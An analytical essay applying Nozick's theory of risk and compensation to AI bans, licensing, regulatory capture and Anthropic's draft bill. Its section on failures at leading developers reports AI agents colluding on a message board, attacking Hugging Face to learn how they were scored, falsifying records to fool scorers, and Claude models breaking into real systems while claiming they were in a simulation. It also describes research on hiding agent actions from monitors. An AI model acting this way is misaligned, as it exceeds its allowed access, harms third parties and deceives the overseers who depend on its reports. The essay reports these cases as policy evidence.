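Someone who trains a model in order to design and release a pathogen has already decided to do wrong, so others may stop him from training it. But most people who build a model with that ability will want it for medicine or other research, and an attack would require a further decision that most of them will never make. On Nozick's test, others may forbid the attack and any preparations for it, but they may not forbid building the model for other purposes.

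This result is demanding because an attack may be much harder to stop than a training run. To forbid the model, a government would need evidence of the developer's plans, which it might have for a terrorist group but would rarely have for a university.

Publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) is different because the decision to do wrong would be someone else's. Nozick gives the example of a person who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems. His first statement of the principle would protect this person, since the plans harm nobody unless a reader decides to rob a bank. By the same reasoning, it would protect a developer who publishes a model that criminals might misuse.

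But Nozick's weaker version rules out only bans based on what the person *himself* might later decide, which leaves the publisher's case open. He also denies that one person's guilt reduces another's. Two murderers may each receive the full punishment, and someone who deliberately persuades another person to commit a crime may share responsibility for it. A developer who publishes weights does not persuade anyone to misuse them, but cannot recall them. If millions of people download a dangerous model, some will probably use it badly. Nozick does not settle whether foreseeing this is enough to make the publisher responsible.

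The law is also unsettled. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an open model from the United States. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the company may be liable under local law, but it is unclear whether the American developer would be. If a published model could escape control without anyone misusing it, though, Nozick's test would allow a ban on publishing it, because no one would need to make a wrong decision for it to cause harm.

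### A shift in power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late 2025 survey in which 272 experts estimated how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Assuming governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts' average estimates were about 17% for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals and 18% for AI that concentrates power in a few hands. The power category is broader than military conquest, since it includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. If only probability mattered, the two risks would justify similar restrictions.

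A state that builds advanced AI may become able to dominate its neighbours, but it would still have to decide to do so. Until it does, Nozick would treat it like a country that is arming but has not decided to attack, and others may not yet act against it. They may act sooner if the state has announced that it will use AI to disarm them, because building the system is then a planned step towards the attack.

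*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a world in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, by methods ranging from cyberattacks to destroying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", and say they are describing a form of deterrence, not recommending attacks. A state might sabotage a rival's project because it feared the rival's advantage or because it feared the rival would lose control of its AI. On Nozick's test, only the fear of lost control could justify the sabotage. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which motive a government had, since the same cyberattack serves both.

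An obvious objection to making a country wait is that it may be too weak to resist by the time its rival decides to attack. Nozick replies that if the rival has good reasons for growing stronger and has not committed itself to any wrong, it is "not absurd" to say that others are not allowed to interfere, even though they will be weaker later. This is a modest defence of a rule that might require a country to wait until it is helpless.

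Good intentions may not last, either. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Its leaders and their aims may change, and its current behavior may reveal little about what it would do if nobody could resist it. Gestures of goodwill that require sacrifice may not help much, because an aggressive state could make the same sacrifices if it expected to gain enough by waiting. Nozick, recalling Lord Acton's warning about power, wondered whether anyone could be sure of his own intentions once he was dominant.

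The objection weakens Nozick's test but does not defeat it, because the objection's reasoning would justify too much. If a country were justified in attacking any rival that might become irresistible, the rival would be justified in attacking first for the same reason. The dominant party would also be the most natural target, since it is closest to having such power. Patell and Guest add that it is not at all clear that AI could give any state a decisive advantage, partly because a rival's nuclear weapons would be hard to neutralise.

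They also suggest an alternative to attack, a "foreclosure guarantee", in which a state acts in advance to make it very difficult or impossible for itself to crush its rivals later. This would answer the objection directly, because the state could no longer make the dangerous decision. But the strongest guarantees they discuss depend on technology that does not yet exist, so for now a worried country would have to rely on weaker assurances.

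In a note, Nozick imagines that country A forbids country B to arm, absorbs it, and then claims that protecting B's citizens compensates them for the ban. He leaves it to the reader to explain why this is aggression. The most likely explanation is that A had no right to forbid B to arm, and under the principle of compensation, A cannot gain that right by compensating B's citizens. Similarly, a dominant party that stopped other countries from building AI only because they were growing stronger could not justify the ban by giving them access to its models, however generous the terms.

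### How much risk is too much

Even when an act is dangerous without any further wrong decision, the danger may be too small to justify a ban. Nozick considers a rule that multiplies the probability of harm to a person, *p*, by the size of the harm, *H*, and counts the act as a violation of that person's rights if

*p* × *H* ≥ *L*,

where *L* is a fixed limit. The rule would allow people to forbid even unlikely harms if they were severe enough.

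However, *H* is the harm to one person. A project with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would cause 8,000 deaths on average, and a government that added up expected deaths might stop it for that reason. But each person's risk is only one in a million, the same as if the project threatened him alone. Because Nozick attributes rights to individuals and rejects adding up their losses, the scale of an extinction does less to justify a ban in his theory than most people who fear extinction would expect.

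It is also hard to set the limit *L*. In the natural rights tradition Nozick works in, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a life is valued at $5 million for compensation, a one-in-500-million chance of death has an expected cost of one cent. A limit of one cent would let people forbid almost everything. If the limit is higher, one has to explain why the certain loss of a penny violates someone's rights when a larger expected loss does not. Nozick saw no principled place to draw the line.

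Without a principled limit, people can only compare estimates of the danger with the risk they are willing to tolerate. These estimates vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares how 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and 241 language models estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The researchers' median answer was 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' answers were much closer together, around a median of 10%. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing what people have written, including surveys of experts, so their agreement is poor evidence that 10% is right.

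An audience at Harvard gave far higher answers to nearly the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). But people who choose to attend a talk on the subject are probably more worried than most. Kauk also notes that the estimates of superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, differ from those of experts in the field by a factor of about ten.

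| Who made the estimate | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or a similar loss of human power, with no date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 241 language models, November 2026 | The same | Median 10% |
| Audience at a Harvard event, before it began | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60% |
| Forecasters in a tournament | Human extinction from AI this century | About 3% |
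| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher, 2023 | That AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic | That something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | 10–25% |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | A catastrophe by 2030 from AI with the wrong goals, without new precautions | About 17% |

The personal estimates by Bengio and Amodei come from Scher and colleagues, and the tournament figure comes from Saeri and colleagues. The expert panel counted much smaller disasters than the tournament did, so its higher figure is not directly comparable. The panel's threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Saeri and colleagues report that tournament forecasts for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but the forecasters used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. They also warn against adding up their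 figures for different risks, because the same disaster could fall under several of them.

Their panel also estimated the risks that would remain if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimate fell from about 17% to 9% for AI with the wrong goals, and from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks. If precautions could remove almost half of the danger, the case for a ban would have to rest mainly on the remaining risk.

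### Many small risks

These estimates concern AI as a whole, but a dominant party that wants to stop a particular developer needs to know how much danger that developer creates. Suppose that 50 developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that their risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

With only ten developers, it would be

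1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1.0%.

If people won't tolerate a risk above 2% a year, the 50 developers together are too dangerous, although none of them comes close to that limit alone. A government might want to license ten and close the other 40.

Nozick would let people jointly prohibit the whole set of activities but, as with his independents, not choose which ones may continue. Nobody has a right to stop a developer whose risk is only 0.1% while leaving an equally safe one alone, so nobody can transfer that right to a government. A vote would not create the right either, since Nozick denies that a person's rights ever depend on whether 51% or 85% of others agree.

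A government could avoid choosing which developers may continue by applying the same safety standard to everyone. If each of the 50 developers cut its yearly risk to 0.02%, all of them could continue and the total would again be about 1%. Nozick doesn't discuss such a standard, and a developer could object that a risk of 0.1% was tolerable on its own. But if people may prohibit all 50 developers, they could reasonably offer to lift the ban for anyone who met the standard. A licence that any sufficiently safe developer can obtain is therefore much easier to defend on Nozick's premises than a fixed number of licences. However, a standard that only the largest companies could afford to meet would have nearly the same effect as choosing those companies directly.

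Nozick also considers judging activities by their value. People allow trains and mines even though these may endanger a passer-by as much as some forms of Russian roulette would. A government might similarly license AI for medical research but not for advertising. But in the state of nature, nobody is entitled to make that judgement for everyone else.

Licensing fewer developers might also achieve less than the example suggests. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 39% with 50 developers and 10% with ten, so a small group could still create an intolerable risk if its methods did not improve. If all the developers used the same method, a single flaw might cause all their systems to fail together. The risk would then be 0.1% a year whether there were 50 developers or ten.

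The total risk from AI can be very serious even when each developer's share looks negligible. If AI had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next 30 years, and 50 developers contributed equally, each would add only about 0.003% a year. Even if the total were 50%, as the Harvard audience thought, each would add less than 0.05% a year. The risk is probably not spread so evenly. If five leading developers created all of it, each one's share would be ten times larger. A general survey therefore cannot show that a particular developer should stop, and a small developer could fairly ask for evidence about its own project.

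Nozick's suggestion that the independents agree on limits among themselves may be more realistic if everyone shares the danger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race to build AI as a series of games and finds that cumulative risks to everyone could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous systems.

### Why paying the victims afterwards is not enough

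Nozick's simplest alternative to a ban is to make whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. He was reluctant to ban acts merely because the person doing them could not pay for a possible accident, since so many ordinary acts carry some risk. But he also asked why some people should bear the harm that comes from other people's freedom.

Liability makes a company careful only up to the amount it can pay. A developer worth $100 billion would lose everything whether it caused $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that insurers cannot solve this problem for the worst AI disasters, and that in an existential catastrophe governments could not pay either.

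Compensation may still be possible for smaller catastrophes. Private insurers cover nuclear accidents up to a ceiling, and governments often help with losses above it. Tran considers similar arrangements for AI, but warns that some disasters could cross borders and be too large for any single state to handle. Countries would then have to pool their money and agree on who was responsible, which rivals may be unwilling to do. If they could do so, a developer with enough coverage would have a good argument against a ban.

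Trout would charge developers a fee before a large training run. The fee would depend on experts' estimates of the danger, and the money could help fund safety research. This would improve on the fees for nuclear power in the United States, which depended on a plant's maximum output, so operators could not lower them by running their plants more carefully. Trout's fees might make AI safer, but they would not compensate the people who bore the remaining risk.

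Paying those people in advance, the option Nozick thought fairest, would be impossibly expensive. If a life is again worth $5 million, a 0.1% yearly risk of death is worth $5,000 to each person. A developer that imposed this risk on all 8 billion people would owe them

$5,000 × 8 billion = $40 trillion

a year, or roughly a third of the world's economic output. No developer could pay that, so requiring the payment would have the same effect as forbidding the project.

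## Whether the party that forbids is safer or is protecting its lead

Some AI projects may be dangerous enough to forbid, but a dominant party deciding which ones would be judging its own competitors, and might conclude too easily that its own projects are safe and theirs are not. Nozick saw the same problem with protection agencies and set limits on what a dominant agency may forbid.

### What a dominant agency may forbid

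Nozick's rules concern procedures for deciding who is guilty. Stricter safeguards protect innocent people from punishment but let more criminals go free, and reasonable people weigh these effects differently. Nobody may forbid a procedure just because it is slightly riskier than his own, even if most people share his preference, since his own will be slightly riskier than somebody else's. People have to tolerate procedures in the "neighborhood" of their own and may forbid only those that are far riskier.

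Under this rule, a developer whose work carries a 1% chance of catastrophe could not stop a rival whose work carries a 1.2% chance, but it might be allowed to stop one whose work carries a 10% chance. If even a 1% chance is intolerable, other people may stop all three developers.

Often nobody knows how risky a procedure is. Nozick holds that people may resist a procedure that is not known to be reliable, and that everyone has a right to enough information to judge whether it is reliable. A person who examines the information and finds the procedure acceptable must let others use it, even if he would have chosen a different one.

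However, the agency may not insist on approving every procedure in advance, because no individual has that right. If individuals had it, a criminal could refuse to approve anyone's procedure and then punish whoever tried to punish him. An agency might use the power more fairly than a criminal would, but nothing guarantees that it will.

The difference matters when a regulator is slow. Suppose a developer publishes good evidence that its model is safe, and the regulator does not read it for a year. Under Nozick's rule the developer may go ahead because it has shown what it had to show, whereas under a licensing system it would have to wait. Nozick expected the difference to shrink in practice, because the agency would publish a list of the procedures it accepted and he thought only a "brave soul" would use one that was not on it.

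An agency that delays a punishment while it investigates may also owe the punisher something for the delay. If it did not know how reliable his procedure was, and the procedure turns out to be reliable, it must compensate him in full. Otherwise it owes him only for the disadvantages the delay causes. Nozick asks who has to prove reliability but does not answer. The answer could decide most disputes about AI, because nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is safe or, before an accident, that it is dangerous.

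### How one party becomes the only judge

The agency's *de facto* monopoly comes from its strength. An independent has the same right to stop unreliable procedures, including the agency's own, but when each thinks the other's procedure is unreliable, the agency wins.

Nozick expects a dominant protective agency to have a strong tendency to find other people's procedures unreliable, even when they are the same as its own. A leading AI company might likewise trust a safety test run by its own staff and doubt the same test run by a rival. The company could be right if its staff were better at testing, but it would probably believe they were better whether or not that was true.

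The position is also profitable. Nozick's agency can promise its customers that "Only those procedures we deem appropriate" will be used on them, a guarantee no competitor can match. An AI company with a similar power could promise its customers that no rival would ever get the company's product withdrawn.

Nozick did not think a neutral judge would always solve the problem. Two groups may each be convinced that the other's methods are dangerous, disagree about who should judge between them, and prefer fighting to losing. He saw no guarantee that a state would settle such disputes, though people sometimes treat it as the authority that does. The United States and China could reach this kind of impasse over AI.

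### Failures at the leading developers

A dominant party would have a better claim to judge others if its own methods were clearly reliable. In 2026 the leading American developers had several serious failures.

On 8 July OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, on a set of hacking exercises. It meant to isolate the agents from one another, and it unintentionally gave many of them impossible tasks. While looking for ways to cheat, some of these agents discovered the others and set up a message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how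 the exercises were scored. In their recorded reasoning, these agents acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of what they had done. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, they had succeeded in some places, though only on a small scale. Their recorded reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer, never people, but a developer relies on such records when it tells others that its systems are safe. Many independent developers publish their models through Hugging Face, the agents' target, so the leading developer was endangering the independents, the reverse of the roles in Nozick's story.

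Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

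In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. In September it revised this view. It now thought that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that it had relied too heavily on their statements. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, but its first judgement of its own model was too lenient. A dominant party might make the same mistake about itself while shutting down another developer.

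Neither company's testing had given enough warning. Anthropic wrote that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model that works for long periods failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, which led OpenAI to suspend internal access. Newer models may be better. In a recreation of one of the break-in scenarios, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic was unsure how much to trust these figures, because the recreation really was a simulation.

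The companies also use automated monitors to watch their agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) examined whether agents could disable or get round OpenAI's monitors. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions, according to Collins (2026), in *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards. The exercise examined what agents could do in principle, so it doesn't show that any agent had actually got round the monitors. An earlier test of some of Anthropic's monitoring, which METR (2026) described in March, also found weaknesses, but none severely undermined the company's main claims about the risk of sabotage.

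METR is a research group that evaluates advanced AI, and it has now agreed terms for four such examinations:

| Subject | Examiners | Time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group | Six days at OpenAI | Mostly one week of events; OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report |
| OpenAI's monitoring | One person from each group | Three weeks | The system as it stood on 21 July; METR has not checked the repairs |
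| Anthropic's monitoring | One person from METR | Three weeks | Only some of the company's systems |
| Claude's four break-ins | METR | Eight weeks at first | Any extension needs both sides' agreement |

This is more scrutiny than most companies accept. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, and OpenAI shared over a thousand complete transcripts. But the companies let the examiners in voluntarily and could refuse next time.

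### How independent developers compare

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' parameters. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey hostile instructions planted to divert them from their task.

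That gap is far too large for the procedures to count as similar. The centre belongs to a government competing with China, and Nozick would expect such a body to judge its rival's methods unreliable. However, anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests, so bias is easier to detect here than in a company's account of its own closed models.

The evaluation measured how well a model resists people who want to misuse it, whereas the American incidents involved agents that did harm nobody had asked them to do. A developer could be good at preventing misuse but bad at keeping control of its agents, so the 2025 figures do not show that DeepSeek was more likely than OpenAI to lose control of a system. Both companies have also released newer models since. Misuse by strangers is also a less certain ground for a ban than loss of control under Nozick's rule about later wrong decisions.

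A company that keeps its model on its own computers has one clear advantage, because it can watch for misuse and cut off the people responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot do this once people run their own copies. But Anthropic could report only the operations it had noticed, so readers cannot tell from these cases what share of misuse it stops.

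Counting known incidents would be an even worse way to compare developers. After finding its fourth break-in, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for others. A developer that searched none would have nothing to report and might look safer. If a dominant party treated every disclosure as a reason to close a laboratory, developers would soon stop disclosing. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the UK AI Security Institute found a further incident in its own testing, when Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Outside tests avoid some of this problem because they don't depend on what a developer chooses to look for.

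The danger also depends on how capable a system is. A careless developer with a weak model may endanger fewer people than a careful one whose agents can break into companies. The Swiss model Apertus was weaker than the leading American models and far more open to outside examination. This evidence gives very little support to a rule that would let the leading developers continue because they were more careful and stop Apertus because it was independent.

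Under Nozick's rules, the leading developers still have the right to resist something much more dangerous than their own work, despite the incidents of 2026. But the incidents make it harder for them to claim that their own work is safe enough to continue while others stop.

### When a ban is worth more than the safety

Nozick expected the duty to compensate to discourage pointless bans. If *S* is the value of the extra security and *C* is the compensation, people will impose a ban only if

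*S* > *C*.

A dominant party that also sells AI may gain customers when its rivals have to stop. If that gain is *G*, the ban is worth imposing whenever

*S* + *G* > *C*.

Suppose that the security is worth $1 billion, the compensation costs $5 billion and the new customers bring in $10 billion. People who cared only about safety would leave the rivals alone, but the dominant party would gain a net $6 billion by banning them. It could pay full compensation and still impose a ban that safety alone did not justify. Compensation would work as Nozick intended only if the dominant party also gave up *G*.

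The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit. A rule may also help large companies unintentionally. When the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018, the economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers of more than 27,000 websites. Within a week, the use of such suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%. The overall change had faded by the end of the year, although it lasted longer in advertising.

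Privacy rules and AI safety rules differ, but both have fixed costs. If testing and paperwork cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04% of it on them, and one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. That could be fair if both companies were equally dangerous, but it would be harder to defend if the smaller one built much less capable systems.

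### The accusations against Anthropic

Critics have accused Anthropic, more than any other developer, of using safety to gain power. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the statement drew more than 1,000 signatures within a week and that the share sale raised over $81 billion.

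Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include AI safety researchers, advocates of open models and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Such different people are unlikely to share a single motive. But some run AI businesses, including a co-founder of Hugging Face, so not all of them are disinterested. A list of signatures is also poor evidence about what any particular law would do.

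Anthropic's general defence is that powerful AI is probably coming anyway, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, quotes the company calling this "a calculated bet". On Nozick's premises, this argument might justify Anthropic's building AI, if its work is tolerably safe, but not its stopping anyone else. The company has not claimed a right to stop others by itself. In its account of the break-ins, it supported coordinated and verifiable pacing of frontier development, which would presumably slow Anthropic down too.

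Anthropic's critics have made two different complaints about its lobbying. Yann LeCun accused it of frightening people into rules that would wipe out open models. Lansing and others complain that it prefers weak rules, and point out that it opposed California's AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Lobbying for either kind of rule could be self-serving. A company that mainly wanted the government to leave it alone would want light rules, but one trying to shut out its rivals would usually want rules that were expensive to follow, because only those would create a monopoly.

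### Tests for a disguised monopoly

Five tests follow from Nozick's rules and from the problem of profit. A ban that fails one may still be justified, but whoever imposes it should have to explain the failure.

1. *The same rule binds the party that forbids.* Since everyone has the right to stop dangerous procedures, nobody can claim an exemption for doing the same thing as the people he stops.
2. *Somebody else judges.* Nozick lets the agency act on its own judgement, so this test asks for more than he did. The reason for it is his own prediction that the agency will favour itself.
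3. *A safe developer can get permission.* If a developer has shown that its methods are reliable enough, the party that forbids has no further ground for stopping it.
4. *The ban is no wider than the risk.* It has to leave alone any project that is about as safe as those it permits.
5. *The party that forbids does not profit from the ban.* If it does, it should at least hand over what it gains from its rivals' absence.

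An outside judge needs more than a company's summary of events. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to establish what agents did, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether the developer's training caused the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the US Senate in September for mandatory independent audits and safety standards set by the government instead of the companies.

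### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls.

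The draft passes the first test because it would apply to Anthropic as well as to its competitors. It also passes the third because a developer could release a model without asking anyone, and the government would have to act to stop it. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft's scope is set by a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a revenue test of $500 million. Apertus would fall below the operations threshold, and most start-ups earn far less than $500 million.

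The draft does worst on outside judgement. A federal court independent of both the company and the government would make the final decision, but the evidence would come largely from evaluators whom developers could pay, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that these evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes a lawyer who expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users, but one critic noticed that the draft did not require it to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

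Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered critics of the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, that the thresholds came from California law, and that Anthropic would revise the parts overriding state laws. Mowshowitz replies that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

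Nozick would have some sympathy with each of them. He lets people resist a procedure before anyone has shown it to be reliable, which supports stopping the model first. He also denies the agency any right to act arbitrarily, and a quick hearing afterwards would help to enforce that. His rule on compensation would also make the government pay for the delay if the model turned out to be safe.

The draft would probably earn Anthropic very little at its rivals' expense, because it would rarely stop them. Its main commercial benefit would be protection from stricter state laws, which would also cover other large developers. The critics may well be right that the draft serves Anthropic's interests, but it would not give Anthropic a monopoly. If anything, the draft would make dangerous models too hard to forbid.

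### Approval before release

According to Lawfare, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. By its own terms, the order did not require licences. In the same month, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Critics quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026) saw this as an escalation of government intervention. Developers may reasonably doubt that the framework is voluntary when the government has just shown that it can force a company to withdraw its models.

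By early December Congress had three serious proposals before it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and allow the government to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest approval rule, since every advanced model would need approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

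The MONITOR Act would forbid anything the regulator had not yet approved, which Nozick said a dominant agency may not do. The Act's defenders could reply that an advanced model is a procedure of unknown reliability until somebody has examined it, and that Nozick lets people resist such procedures. That reply holds until the developer has provided enough evidence, but it doesn't justify continuing the ban merely because the regulator is slow. A law could respect this distinction by setting a deadline after which a developer that had supplied the required evidence could release its model, unless the regulator gave reasons against it.

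Approval does fairly well on the first two tests among American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic would need permission just as a newcomer would, and neither would judge the other. The judge would still depend on an administration that may have favourites, so companies would need a right of appeal to the courts. Published standards would help with the third test. Without them, a developer could not know what it had to show, and an official could always ask for more.

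The fourth test depends on which models count as advanced. A threshold that covered only systems able to cause a catastrophe would be easy to defend. One that also covered every large open-weight model would need a better argument, part of which could be that a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. The regulator could ask more of a developer that wanted to publish a model's weights than of one that could still switch its model off.

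Delay would affect competitors unequally. A model that would earn $1 billion over a year, at an even rate, loses about $82 million if its release is delayed by 30 days. A company that already sells a successful model can afford this more easily than a company waiting to sell its first, so established developers might benefit from an approval requirement even if the regulator treated everyone alike. The government could reduce that advantage by reviewing small developers' models free of charge and paying developers for delays that turned out to be unnecessary. It would also have to avoid exploiting the delay, for instance by using a model's hacking abilities while the public waited.

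The same system would look much more like Nozick's dominant agency if it were applied to foreign developers. If American officials decided whether a Chinese or Swiss model could enter the American market, they would be judging competitors of American companies. That might still be acceptable, since a ban would apply only in the United States and other countries could decide for themselves. But if the United States used chip controls or threats to stop those models from being built or sold anywhere, the developers would have no outside judge to appeal to, and American companies would gain the customers those developers lost.

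## How much compensation would be owed

A dominant party that stops an AI project may owe its developer nothing if the project was reckless or the developer has good alternatives. When it does owe compensation, the amount can differ by billions of dollars depending on which of the three measures in Nozick's text is used.

### Three measures and an invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A country plans to build its own AI model, which would be worth $5 billion a year to it and cost $2 billion a year. A dominant party forbids the project because it might cause a catastrophe. The country can buy access to a foreign model instead, which would be worth $4 billion a year and cost $2.6 billion. Its yearly gain from AI therefore falls from

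5 − 2 = $3 billion

to

4 − 2.6 = $1.4 billion.

*Full compensation* would leave the country no worse off than it would have been without the ban, so it equals the difference between these two figures, $1.6 billion a year. Since Nozick expects people to limit their losses, the country could not refuse to buy access and then claim the whole $3 billion.

*Compensation for disadvantages* is smaller. Suppose that a country with access to a good foreign model is in a normal position. The extra $1 billion that its own model would have been worth is then a loss but not a disadvantage. What hampers the country is that access costs more than it had planned to spend, and the difference is

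2.6 − 2 = $0.6 billion.

*Market compensation* is the price the country could have obtained by negotiating. The country would accept no less than $1.6 billion. If the ban is worth $10 billion a year to the people it protects, they would pay no more than that. The price could fall anywhere between these two amounts, and would be $5.8 billion if the two sides divided the gain equally.

Nozick defends the lowest measure. He sees a good reason to pay nothing, because people may restrain someone dangerous, and a good reason to pay in full, because that person might never have harmed anyone. He compares his answer to the combined effect of two forces pulling in different directions, and denies that it splits the difference between the two reasons. But working out a combined effect requires knowing how strong each force is, and Nozick does not explain how to measure the strength of the two reasons.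 Rabinowitz (1978) points out in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral dissertation on Nozick's theory of risk, that Nozick offers no other argument for the principle.

Some people may think that the country should not lose anything merely because others cannot tell whether its project is dangerous. They would defend full compensation, and they could quote Nozick's own complaint about making the epileptic driver bear the whole burden of other people's ignorance. The country still bears $1 billion of that burden under his principle.

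Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, explains that Nozick would use market compensation only when the people paying are better off for having the other party to trade with. That might be true if the country gave up a harmless project so that others could use the chips and electricity. Even then, nobody can discover the right price without bargaining, so Handfield sees a strong presumption against imposing a ban and paying afterwards, unless the payment is so generous that nobody could reasonably complain.

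Competition can also lower a negotiated price. Suppose ten countries have similar projects, and the total danger would be tolerable if any five stopped. A country that held out for $5 billion would lose the deal to one that asked for $4 billion, and the price would drop towards $1.6 billion. If all ten had to stop, none would have a competitor. Nozick saw no reason why someone without competitors should charge a monopolist's price for not endangering people.

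### Subtracting what the country saves

Under Nozick's principle, people who forbid an epileptic to drive need pay him only the difference between the cost of taxis and what he saves on a car, insurance, petrol and repairs. In the same way, the country can add the $2 billion it saves to the $0.6 billion it receives and buy access.

The dominant party could also compensate in kind, by selling the country access for $2 billion. Nozick caps what the agency may charge an independent who is short of money, and this limits what a monopolist could gain by raising its prices. If the dominant party were the only supplier and raised the price of access to $3.5 billion, it would owe the country $1.5 billion, so the country would still pay $2 billion overall.

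The subtraction is fair only if what the person saves is money. An independent who punishes wrongdoers himself spends time and effort on it, and he cannot buy a protection policy with those. Unless he has other money to spare, he would have to go without protection or find paid work to afford it. Nozick says that the agency may not leave him with that choice. If *P* is the price of the substitute, *K* is the money the ban saves him, and *R* is what else he can spare without being disadvantaged, the agency owes

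*P* − *K* − *R*,

or nothing if the result is negative.

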